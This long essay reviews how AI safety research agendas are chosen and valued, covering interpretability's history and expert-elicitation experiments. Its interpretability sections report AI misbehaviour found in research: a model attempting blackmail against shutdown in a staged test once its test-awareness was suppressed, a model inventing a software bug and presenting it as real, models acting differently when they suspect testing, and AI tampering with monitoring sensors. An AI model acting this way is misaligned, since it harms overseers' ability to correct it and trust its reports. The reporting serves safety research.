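Wentworth thinks most safety researchers choose problems where progress is easy to show. He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, realises she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He carries on and funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether his work makes disaster less likely.

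This kind of selection can work fast. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and at each funding round 20 per cent of those still working on hard problems and 80 per cent of those still working on easy ones continue. After three rounds, about one person is still working on hard problems and 51 on easy ones.

Wentworth thinks people also flinch from hard problems. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, sees that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without reliable sensors, finds nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier problem. She may then tell herself that working on it is useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Company leaders who want to build powerful AI quickly face a similar temptation to adopt whichever theory of safety permits it.

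These stories would explain why the field made a mistake, if it has made one, but they are not evidence that it has. As Wentworth admits, the easy problems could also be the right ones to work on. Alice and Bob would make the same choices even if ELK were impossible and debate were useful.

His argument that recruitment is to blame is weaker. He thinks the field draws too heavily on ordinary science undergraduates from effective altruist student clubs, and needs people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics doctorate. A commenter with figures from MATS replied that only about 20 per cent of the fellows in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted are working professionals.

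### Replies from people who work on current models

Many researchers think safety can come from combining several imperfect measures. One commenter on Wentworth's essay said they would drop both ELK and debate if theoretical arguments ruled out a "hodge-podge" of partial solutions, but that the existing arguments don't.

Suppose five safeguards each catch half of all dangerous failures, independently of one another. About 3 per cent of failures would get past all five. But Soares expects a single event, the jump in abilities, to defeat many safeguards at once. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the jump defeats all five, the figure rises to 22.5 per cent, and adding more safeguards that the jump would also defeat could not bring it below 20 per cent. The case for partial measures therefore depends heavily on whether they would all fail for the same reason.

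Another reply is that people discover the real problems by building things. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks, and argues that alignment will probably advance the same way. A commenter on Wentworth's essay quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun's 2017 remark that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. But engineers could learn from boilers that exploded, and Soares fears an AI failure that would leave nobody to learn from it.

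Leo Gao, also replying to Wentworth, compared the critics of empirical safety work to older specialists in language and vision who had insisted that neural networks learned only surface patterns, so making the networks bigger could not be progress towards real understanding. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale. Work that looks shallow can therefore turn out to be the start of real progress.

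Wentworth answered that people can often tell that work won't carry over. His test is whether the work would still be relevant once someone had solved the rest of the problem, since much else would have changed by then. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might be on track if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. His low opinion of much empirical work therefore depends partly on how soon he expects dangerous AI.

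People who want more work on the hard problems also disagree about what those problems are. Christiano, for example, responded to one of Yudkowsky's lists with 27 points of disagreement. A commenter concluded that most people must be wrong about what the hard part is, and that stubbornly pursuing a doomed approach has probably harmed the field as much as working on problems because they are easier. Many leading agendas of 2018 have made little progress since.

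In a 2025 discussion of a funder's call for safety research, one researcher doubted that ordinary work on better training methods adds much, arguing that AI companies will find the methods that make models more useful anyway and probably won't adopt the others. Someone who develops such methods replied that they involve many fiddly choices, and that a company trying one for the first time when trouble appears will get poor results. This is a good reason to start early, but only on methods that companies will eventually want.

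About a year after Wentworth's essay appeared, a reviewer on LessWrong wrote that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was researchers sensibly choosing tractable problems. Another reviewer found Wentworth's description of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste can do great work out of curiosity, without aiming directly at the problem.

Some researchers also expect AI systems to do much of the later safety research, so they think today's work only has to make those systems trustworthy enough to help. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* warns that the same AI assistant could speed up the rest of the company's work. Suppose safety needs 30 more years of research at the current pace and dangerous AI is 10 years away. An assistant that triples the speed of both cuts these times to 10 years and about 3 years, so safety still comes too late. If it triples only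 the speed of safety research, both take 10 years. The plan is therefore much more promising if developers commit most of this new labour to safety.

### Critch's ratings of research areas

Most of these arguments concern single agendas. Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten whole areas of research out of ten on three criteria:

- Helpfulness: how much new work in the area would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, allowing for the fact that other people may put the results to harmful use.
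- Educational value: how much a researcher who wants to prevent extinction would learn by working in the area.
- Neglect: how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, with separate scores for 2015, 2020 and 2030.

Critch called the scores entirely subjective and gave almost no weight to other researchers' opinions. The table shows his two highest and two lowest helpfulness scores, along with his score for agent foundations.

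| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch thinks computer scientists help most when they show that something the public may demand of AI companies is technically possible. Companies then find it harder to say that nobody can do it. Work on making AI systems accountable can eventually make the companies accountable too. Interpretability may also let institutions that rely on AI understand one another well enough to cooperate.

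Robustness research makes AI systems work reliably in conditions that differ from their training, and preference learning teaches them what people want. Companies need both kinds of work to sell products, so Critch expects that progress in these areas will mainly bring products to market sooner.

Agent foundations gets only 3 for helpfulness, because an advertiser, for example, could use a deep understanding of decision-making to manipulate people. Yet Soares counts several theorists in this area among the few people working on the hard problem. Both men are trying to prevent human extinction and think interpretability deserves more work, but they disagree about agent foundations, one of the field's oldest programmes.

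Multiplying Critch's scores for helpfulness and neglect in 2020, which he does not do himself, gives accountability 56, interpretability 48, agent foundations 24 and preference learning 1. Seven of the ten areas are within a factor of about 3 of one another. The scores are judgements, and an 8 need not mean eight times as much as a 1, but taken at face value they suggest that avoiding the worst areas matters a lot and choosing among the others matters much less.

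In the comments, Christiano challenged the low scores. Critch assumes that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so better research only brings the release date forward. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. It might have released one with 4 for reliability and 6 for speed. If research raises reliability to 6, the company can release the product with a speed of 4, and the public gets a more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he treats it as roughly the only factor.

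Christiano also thought Critch had left out the most direct reason to work on alignment, which is that if developers can better control what their systems try to do, fewer systems will competently do things nobody wants. Another commenter said Critch's view would make sense only if alignment were so easy that any product good enough to pass a company's own review would be safe.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that most public demands will take the form "make your system fair" or "make it honest". To meet them, developers have to teach a system which behaviour counts as fair and then make sure it behaves that way in new situations. Those tasks belong largely to preference learning and robustness, the two areas Critch scored lowest. This makes it hard to score areas separately when one depends on another.

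Another objection was that some demands for accountability do harm, because established companies sometimes capture their regulators and use the rules to keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Critch also argues that progress in alignment brings forward the release of powerful systems and leaves less time to agree on treaties governing them. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which covers a longer report he wrote with David Krueger, contains the same warning. If the warning is right, some safety programmes have negative value. Soares thinks some newcomers to the field end up improving AI capabilities "with a thin veneer of alignment research".

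Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives the most detailed history of how this may have happened. Christiano and other safety researchers there developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Their work applying it to language models led to InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Other safety-minded staff worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. ChatGPT drew on both projects, and a member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". The launch of ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into AI.

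Christiano has said that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo disputes this. He cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The finding rebuts Christiano's claim only if the larger model had already been trained on good examples, as Ngo says it had. Even then, it shows that RLHF made models more appealing but doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to produce something similar.

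Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would slow progress at first but make it faster and more abrupt later, once people realised what the models could do. Ngo thinks safety researchers have used this argument far too freely. Each group speeds up one ingredient of AI progress and assumes that a shortage of another will limit the damage. If different groups speed up all the ingredients, there will be no shortage left to limit it.

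The excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway has a similar weakness. According to Ngo, the person most likely to have done it was often another safety researcher with the same excuse. Each could be right that someone else would have done their work, even though together they made AI arrive sooner. Ngo is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, so his history is better evidence that safety work can speed up AI than that any particular programme did net harm.

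Whether a programme does harm depends on how much it shortens the time left to prepare. Suppose every extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A technique that directly lowers the chance by 1 point but brings dangerous systems three months closer still does good, because losing three months raises the chance by only half a point. If it brings them a full year closer, it does more harm than good.

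### Choosing when the views conflict

An engineer choosing a programme does not have to decide which side is right. Suppose X is a theoretical programme aimed at the hard problem and Y studies current models. If Soares's view is correct, X is worth 100 and Y is worth 1. If the empirical researchers are correct, the values are reversed. Someone who gives Soares's view a probability p should value them as follows:

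X = 100p + (1 − p)

Y = p + 100(1 − p)

| Credence in Soares's view | Expected value of X | Expected value of Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 50.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 80.2 | 20.8 | about 3.9 |
| 90% | 90.1 | 10.9 | about 8.3 |
| 99% | 99.0 | 2.0 | about 50 |

Each side believes in a hundredfold gap in its own favour, but someone who is 80 per cent sure of one view should act on a gap of less than fourfold. Even if each side believed in a gap of a million to one, the ratio would stay just below 4, because it can never exceed the odds the person gives to the favoured view, which here are 4 to 1. The engineer could then sensibly choose Y if she would be more than four times as productive there.

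The differences in value between programmes stay large for someone who is very confident in one view. Soares thinks the hard problem is very likely real, so he can consistently believe that a few programmes are worth far more than the rest. A newcomer would need good reasons to be 99 per cent sure of either view, since people who have studied the question for years still disagree.

They can also stay large when the stakes are higher on one view than on the other. Suppose the danger is smaller on the empirical researchers' view, so that if they are right, Y is worth 10 and X only 0.1. Someone who gives Soares's view a 20 per cent chance should then value X at about 20 and Y at about 8, so she should choose X even though she thinks Soares is probably wrong.

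Neither view clearly implies higher stakes for one person's career. Soares's view implies more danger, but if the necessary theory would take a century, one more theorist may change very little. The empirical researchers may expect less danger but still think each new colleague can do more to reduce it.

The calculation also changes if a third programme is valuable on both views. A programme worth 60 on either view would beat X and Y at even credence, though X would be better for someone 80 per cent sure of Soares's view. Interpretability is a natural candidate, since Soares and Critch both support it, for different reasons. X is also less attractive if it could do harm. If it is worth 100 on one view and −100 on the other, its expected value at even credence is zero, so a programme worth 1 on both views is better.

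Finally, the engineer can study the arguments before she chooses. If doing so raised her confidence in either view from 50 to 80 per cent, the expected value of her best option would rise by nearly 60 per cent, from 50.5 to 80.2. That gain would easily justify a few months' work.

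## Interpretability as a test of whether a programme's value can be foreseen

Interpretability, which both Soares and Critch support, is a good test of whether people can recognise valuable research in advance. In 2023, supporters and critics wrote down what they expected from it, and experiments have since tested some of those expectations. The stakes were large because the young field was growing quickly. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for 80,000 Hours in 2025, says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

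### What researchers hoped for from sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in the list rarely means anything to a person, because the model seems to store more concepts than the list has numbers, so each number helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to reproduce each list accurately by combining only a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which sometimes has more than 100,000 entries. Researchers hoped that each entry would stand for one concept a person could recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an intention to deceive.

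The most ambitious hope, which Nanda called enumerative safety, was to list every concept in a model and search the list for dangerous abilities or intentions. An early progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives its two main goals as making SAEs work on larger models and studying the basic science of SAEs.

### The critique of 2023

Nanda published a list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce risk. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) went through the list and rejected most of it. He wrote in August, before the main papers on SAEs in language models appeared later that year, but he already doubted the approach would work.

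Segerie's broadest claim was that anyone who wants to do something with interpretability can probably do it better without it. For example, researchers knew from measuring models' behaviour that models suddenly learn to copy sequences during training. Interpretability added only the finding that a certain internal structure forms at the same moment. Segerie also expected that if DeepMind announced finding deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would probably have played a larger part than interpretability.

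Segerie thought enumerative safety was doomed because a concept isn't dangerous in itself. A part of a network that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns. Researchers had already labelled the neurons of vision models automatically, and this had not changed how anyone made those models safer. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help catch deception, and Segerie put the field at level 2.

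In the discussion under the essay, Ngo strongly disagreed. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie replied that the same defence would work for any research direction. Hubinger thought the other ways of detecting deception were even harder. A researcher at DeepMind described the team's work as a bet on creating new abilities that later safety techniques could build on.

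A newcomer reading this exchange could not have learned whether SAEs would work, because experienced people disagreed and nobody had yet compared SAEs with simpler methods on a practical task. She could still see that the area was getting crowded. Ngo rejected most of the essay but accepted, based on Segerie's figures on junior researchers' projects, that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. That judgement required only a headcount, and it bears directly on how much one more person would add.

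Deferring to Segerie, the best-known critic, would not have steered her away from SAEs either. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that he had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs, although he still saw big problems with them.

### The experiment at DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team, published their test of SAEs in March 2025. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model to compare an SAE's dictionary with, so the team tested whether SAEs helped with a task that matters outside interpretability research, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot.

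The rival method was a linear probe, a much older technique that needs much less computation. Researchers collect examples of harmful and harmless requests, then find the weighted sum of the model's activations that best separates the two. The team expected probes to do well on familiar kinds of request but to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They thought a detector that used only a few SAE entries would be more likely to capture the real concept, and so would stay more accurate when the requests changed.

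They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples from a chat version of Google's Gemma 2 model. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking but harmless requests that were not in the training data.

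They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on the new ones. The best single SAE entry did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Detectors that combined up to about 20 entries nearly matched the probe on familiar requests but fell behind on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

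Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On the new requests, this probe scored about 0.05 lower than the ordinary probe, putting about 1 pair in 20 in the wrong order rather than about 1 in 1,000. The SAE had evidently lost information that the detector needed.

SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the entries that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other giveaways before the final comparison, which also made the linear probe more reliable. The task also suited probes, since harmful intent is a danger that researchers can already name and find examples of. They cannot train a probe to detect a danger nobody has thought of. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs to detect known dangers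 than against using them to explore a model.

Other research pointed the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE-based detectors with simple ones on many datasets. It found no consistent advantage for SAEs under conditions meant to favour them, such as scarce data and unreliable labels. The team's first results had looked better, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called the newer ones "substantially more negative". Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both projects, so the two results are not fully independent, but other groups had found that SAEs also disappointed at erasing knowledge and steering models.

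### Who saw it coming

Segerie's broadest claim fits the result well. But it applied to nearly all interpretability, so a newcomer could not have used it to tell which method within the programme to avoid.

Interpretability researchers knew about many of the flaws. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists problems with SAEs. Nanda co-wrote it with researchers from DeepMind, Anthropic and more than a dozen other organisations. His team still expected SAEs to have an advantage on new jailbreaks, and the result surprised them. If people who had built some of the best SAEs in the world misjudged a test of their own tool, a graduate choosing a first job could hardly have predicted the result better by reasoning about it.

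Someone who judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by the literature of 2024 would probably have overestimated how useful they were, because researchers tend to publish successes. Kantamneni and colleagues remark in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that surprisingly few papers had reported SAEs failing to help with practical tasks.

A fairly ordinary experiment did answer the question, though. Linear probes were already familiar, and DeepMind had publicly released SAEs for its Gemma models. After that release, a newcomer with some engineering skill could have learned more from a few months of comparing the two methods than from another year of reading arguments.

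### What the team did next

Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority and guessed that the field had invested too much in it. They found their result disheartening, but said it would not have been enough without the other negative findings. They still recommended SAEs for some purposes, such as exploring strange behaviour in a model, and thought some work on the method's basic limitations was worth doing.

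Their reason illustrates how a heavy tail affects expected value. They thought the large investment in SAEs had made most sense when it seemed SAEs might transform all of interpretability. Suppose a method has a 5 per cent chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worth 10. Its expected value is 59.5. If the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, the expected value drops to about 15, even though the method is just as useful day to day. A team can therefore sensibly leave a method that works moderately well once the extreme outcome seems much less likely.

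Around the start of December 2025, the team described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its members had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. They now choose problems that seem important for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and measure progress on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's summary advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and to design new ones only when those fail. Segerie had recommended much the same in 2023, as an argument against most of the programme.

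*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supported the change with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there studied whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that someone is testing it, and adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

Some people in the field think this approach gives up too much. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton predicting how mechanics would change the world before he had invented it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes the related objection that if researchers have to beat simple methods on a practical measure, work that mainly improves understanding will disappear. This is close to Wentworth's complaint that the field rewards visible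 progress.

But understanding is hard to judge without an outside test. For example, researchers improved SAEs for years by the field's own measures, such as how accurately they reproduced activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that those gains did not carry over well to practical tasks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues agree with DeepMind's team on the need for an outside test. They think the field needs better standards of evaluation more than it needs new methods, and would judge an insight by whether it lets someone make a concrete decision. DeepMind's team still leaves room for research driven by curiosity, provided researchers limit the time they spend on it and check their findings on a practical task.

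### Amodei's case for urgency

About a month after the DeepMind report, the head of Anthropic argued in *The urgency of interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) that interpretability needed more effort. He held that nobody could stop AI progress but people could influence the order in which things got built. He wanted something like an MRI scanner for AI before models became much more powerful. Without one, he said, it was hard to get solid evidence that a model was deceptive or sought power, because nobody could directly observe what it was thinking. He took recent discoveries of concepts inside models as a sign that such a scanner may be possible, but worried that AI capabilities were improving faster than interpretability.

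The two leading companies disagreed about less of the field than the engineer from the earlier sections might have concluded from reading both documents that spring. DeepMind's researchers had lowered their estimate of one method, while Amodei was arguing for the goal. His argument also concerns how much success would be worth and how soon it would be needed, neither of which makes success more likely. Anthropic has a large interpretability team, which gives him good information but also a reason to favour the subject.

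### What changed in 2026

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores well if the second copy can rebuild the original accurately.

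Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent tried to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Anthropic had run an earlier version of the exercise with four teams of human researchers, whose tools included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and interpretability tools had helped by leading investigators back to the training data that caused the behaviour. The agent had no access to that data. It found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. That is at least a fourfold improvement, though the agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time.

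Anthropic also used the method in its pre-release assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was wrongly convinced the user was a native speaker of the other language, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In a test of whether a model would act destructively while coding, the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test in 16 per cent of cases, although its output never mentioned this. The same signs appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations.

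The descriptions sometimes mention details that are not in the text, and a false statement about a model's reasoning is harder to catch than a false quotation. Nobody can check directly whether a model suspects it is being tested, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs of suspicion after they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the signs reflect actual suspicion. The method also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

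In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presented the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs fewer resources. For each word or part of a word that a model can output, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations alters the model's tendency to output it, now or later, and average the effect over a thousand texts. Anyone with these averages can turn an activation into a short ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, whether or not it ever does.

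They applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which the model reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Words such as "leverage", "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. The researchers then suppressed the activation patterns behind about thirty words like "fake" and "fictional". The rate at which the model remarked that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and its blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model had avoided blackmail partly because it recognised the test, which is useful to know for anyone who relies on such tests.

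Gurnee and colleagues describe several cases from the pre-release assessment of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a software bug, so it decided to invent one and present it as real. "Panic" and "fake" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything suggesting deception. The researchers do not claim that watching the lens is enough to catch a dangerous model. A well-practised bad habit might not show up in it, and the lens can only show concepts that have a short name.

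These results count against Segerie's general claim. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that such a critique says interpretability will make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of cases, so plausible examples of it helping are a fair reply. It is less clear whether the help is noticeable. Interpretability has been used to correct faulty training data and has made some test results less reassuring, but Anthropic's account of its new method doesn't mention the company delaying a release because of interpretability findings. Nearly all the evidence also comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. The company released code for both tools, and *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the lens, reproduces a small example on an openly available model. This suggests the lens works on other models, but doesn't confirm what happened inside Claude.

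It is doubtful that anyone could have foreseen much in 2023. The DeepMind researcher's bet on creating new abilities looks decent in hindsight, but the researcher did not specify which abilities or when they would appear. The more specific expectation that SAEs would be the way to read a model's intentions did not come true.

### People who changed methods

Interpretability research continued after SAEs disappointed, largely because the same people moved on to other methods. Subhash Kantamneni was the first author of the 2025 paper that reported disappointing results for SAEs. A year later he was one of three lead authors of Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu, who had helped write the 2025 list of open problems, also worked on the Anthropic paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to comparing versions of a model, studying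 models that researchers have trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length, and it reports that its skills and tools carried over.

SAEs remained useful as secondary tools. Gurnee and colleagues used them to check whether the patterns their lens had found were special, and they recommend using the lens and SAEs together in audits.

Suppose a researcher spends two years on a method that turns out to be worthless, then two years on one that produces 10 units of value a year. If her skills carry over completely, she produces 20 units in four years. If she has to spend one of the last two years retraining, she produces 10. Transferable skills therefore double her output, but it is still only half of the 40 units she would have produced by choosing the better method from the start.

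A former organiser of ARENA, a training course for people who want to work on AI safety, told Segerie in 2023 that the course's final projects were mainly meant to build engineering skill and experience of working in groups, and secondarily to produce safety results. By that standard, a student project can succeed even if its research method is bound to fail.

Author lists probably make the transition look easier than it was, because they include only people who found a place in the next project, not anyone who spent two years on SAEs and then left the field. Moving between two ways of reading activations is also much easier than moving from interpretability to AI policy.

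### How much one programme can say about the spread

The history of SAEs is better evidence about how accurately people can pick out valuable programmes than about how much programmes differ in value. Experienced people misjudged a method they knew well, but this is only one case. Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that experts predict the results of such experiments correctly 80 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent. One wrong prediction should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50 to about 71 per cent. The members of DeepMind's team shared much the same information and reasons, so their mistakes count as roughly one wrong prediction rather than eight.

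Estimating σ would require the values of many programmes on a common scale, but interpretability is only one programme and has no agreed value. Nobody knows how much risk Anthropic reduced by finding the faulty training data, or how that compares with a year of work on unlearning or control. SAEs turned out to be worth less than their supporters had hoped, but this gap between expected and realised value would look the same whether programmes differed in value twofold or a thousandfold.

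Interpretability is also unusual because it attracted hundreds of people and several well-funded companies, so it had enough researchers to test a favourite method, abandon it and try others. A programme with five people might have ended when its main method failed. A fairer test would take all the agendas that existed in 2023, including the obscure ones, and compare what people expected of each with what it produced.

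An engineer considering joining an SAE team in 2023 could not have known how the method would turn out, but she could have asked what result would persuade the team to stop. Nanda's team eventually ran an experiment that could change its mind, and an applicant would have had good reason to prefer a team that planned to run such an experiment early.

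## What experts said when asked to put numbers on safety research

Estimating how widely research programmes differ in value requires rating many of them on one scale. Nobody can measure those values, so a few people have asked experts to judge them. Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute ran two such experiments in 2022, first with research documents and then with AI safety grants.

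### Fifteen documents

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare fifteen documents, ranging from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers saw two documents at a time in an app and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

All six researchers thought the documents differed enormously in value. One researcher's answers implied that the most valuable document was about 126,000 times as valuable as the least, and another's implied about 4 trillion times. But the documents included a forum comment and a founding paper, which are bound to differ greatly in value, so these ratios are weak evidence about research agendas. The experiment is more useful as evidence of how well people can make such estimates. The six ranked the documents fairly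 similarly, but their ratios sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

The participants also contradicted themselves. One of them, Misha Yagudin, rated one document twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These ratings imply that the first is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but he put it at 33 times when he compared them directly. If the errors in these four comparisons were independent and equally large, we would expect a discrepancy of about this size when each answer is typically 3.5 times too high or too low. Another participant tried hard to be consistent, but one document still came out 10 times as valuable as another by one chain of comparisons and 50,000 times by a different chain. Sempere chose these cases to illustrate inconsistency, and the participants spent only an hour or two on the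 task, so typical comparisons made with more thought would probably be more consistent.

### Nine grants

Sempere then applied the idea to AI safety in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. The experiment covered all nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. They totalled about $4.1 million. The two largest, of over $1.1 million each, paid for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley and for a class of AI fellows. The others supported research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, machine learning security research at Stanford, policy seminars, a retraining programme at MIRI, scholarships for two students, and two research organisations, AI Impacts and Ought.

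Sempere chose six friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted, four of whom had also valued the documents. They estimated how much good each grant had done compared with the others, allowing for what would have happened without it. They gave ranges they were 90 per cent sure of, such as "1 to 10 times as valuable". They used both the app and a second method, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind and then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.

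The two methods often gave incompatible answers. Five participants used both methods on all nine grants, and in 19 of the resulting 45 pairs the ranges did not overlap. One participant had six of these mismatched pairs and another had one. Differences in values or knowledge between participants cannot explain the mismatches, because each pair came from one person answering the same question twice. People who are 90 per cent sure of a range should rarely give another that misses it completely, so in these cases the participants were far too confident in at least one of their answers.

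After seeing their two sets of estimates side by side, the participants gave a single best guess for each grant, scaled so that all nine added up to 100. One participant gave 71 to the Oxford grant and 21.2 to the scholarships, which made the Oxford grant 3.3 times as valuable as the next best in that participant's view. Many of the others also gave most of the value to one grant and almost nothing to several.

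These figures don't take the cost of the grants into account. The Oxford grant was $429,770. Open Philanthropy estimated that the scholarships would cost about $159,000 over two years, depending on future tuition fees and exchange rates. The table shows this participant's values divided by the cost.

| Grant | Cost | Share of total value | Value per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, global politics of AI | $429,770 | 71 | about 16.5 |
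| Scholarships for two students | about $159,000 | 21.2 | about 13.3 |
| The other seven together | about $3.56 million | 7.8 | about 0.2 |

By this participant's estimates, the Oxford grant was only about 1.2 times as valuable per dollar as the scholarships, but about 75 times as valuable per dollar as the other seven grants taken together, which received 86 per cent of the money. Adjusting for cost therefore removes most of the gap between the top two grants but leaves a very large gap between them and the rest.

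This is still weak evidence about research agendas. Only the Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley grants were labelled as research, and the Oxford one was for governance. The rest paid for training, seminars or an organisation's general costs, so the participants were mostly comparing recipients. They were also valuing Open Philanthropy's money rather than the work it paid for, so a grant to an excellent team that could easily have raised the money elsewhere deserves a low score. And they were judging the grants in hindsight, after about four years, so a lopsided result may partly reflect luck nobody could have foreseen in 2018. Sempere wasn't sure everyone had understood this, because many of the ranges were narrow enough to suggest that people were estimating expected value instead.

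### Why the agreement after discussion proves little

About a month later, the participants discussed the grants for an hour (one only read the notes) and then made new estimates. This time their ranges mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, one person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Another's ran from −16 to 54, because that person thought the grant might have done harm. The other four ranges started between 20 and 48 and ended between 90 and 233. All six ranges overlap, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because the first is so wide that it would overlap with almost anything, and the six share only the values between 48 and 54.

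People can converge because they have learned the same facts, or because they don't want to contradict a friend. Suppose six people each make an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. The error in their average estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.4. If they talk for an hour and all adopt the most confident person's estimate, the standard deviation of the error returns to 1, unless that person also knows the most. Sempere points out that deferring can improve the estimates if the group correctly identifies who knows most about each grant.

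The participants had also read the same briefing, which contained some of Sempere's opinions about the grants. Some participants complained about this, while others found the opinions useful. Part of the apparent convergence may even come from the reporting, because he accidentally reported means for the first round and medians for the second. For a lognormal range of 1 to 1,000, the median is about 32 but the mean is about 290, because a few very high possibilities pull the mean up. Two people who disagree about the extremes can therefore have similar medians and very different means.

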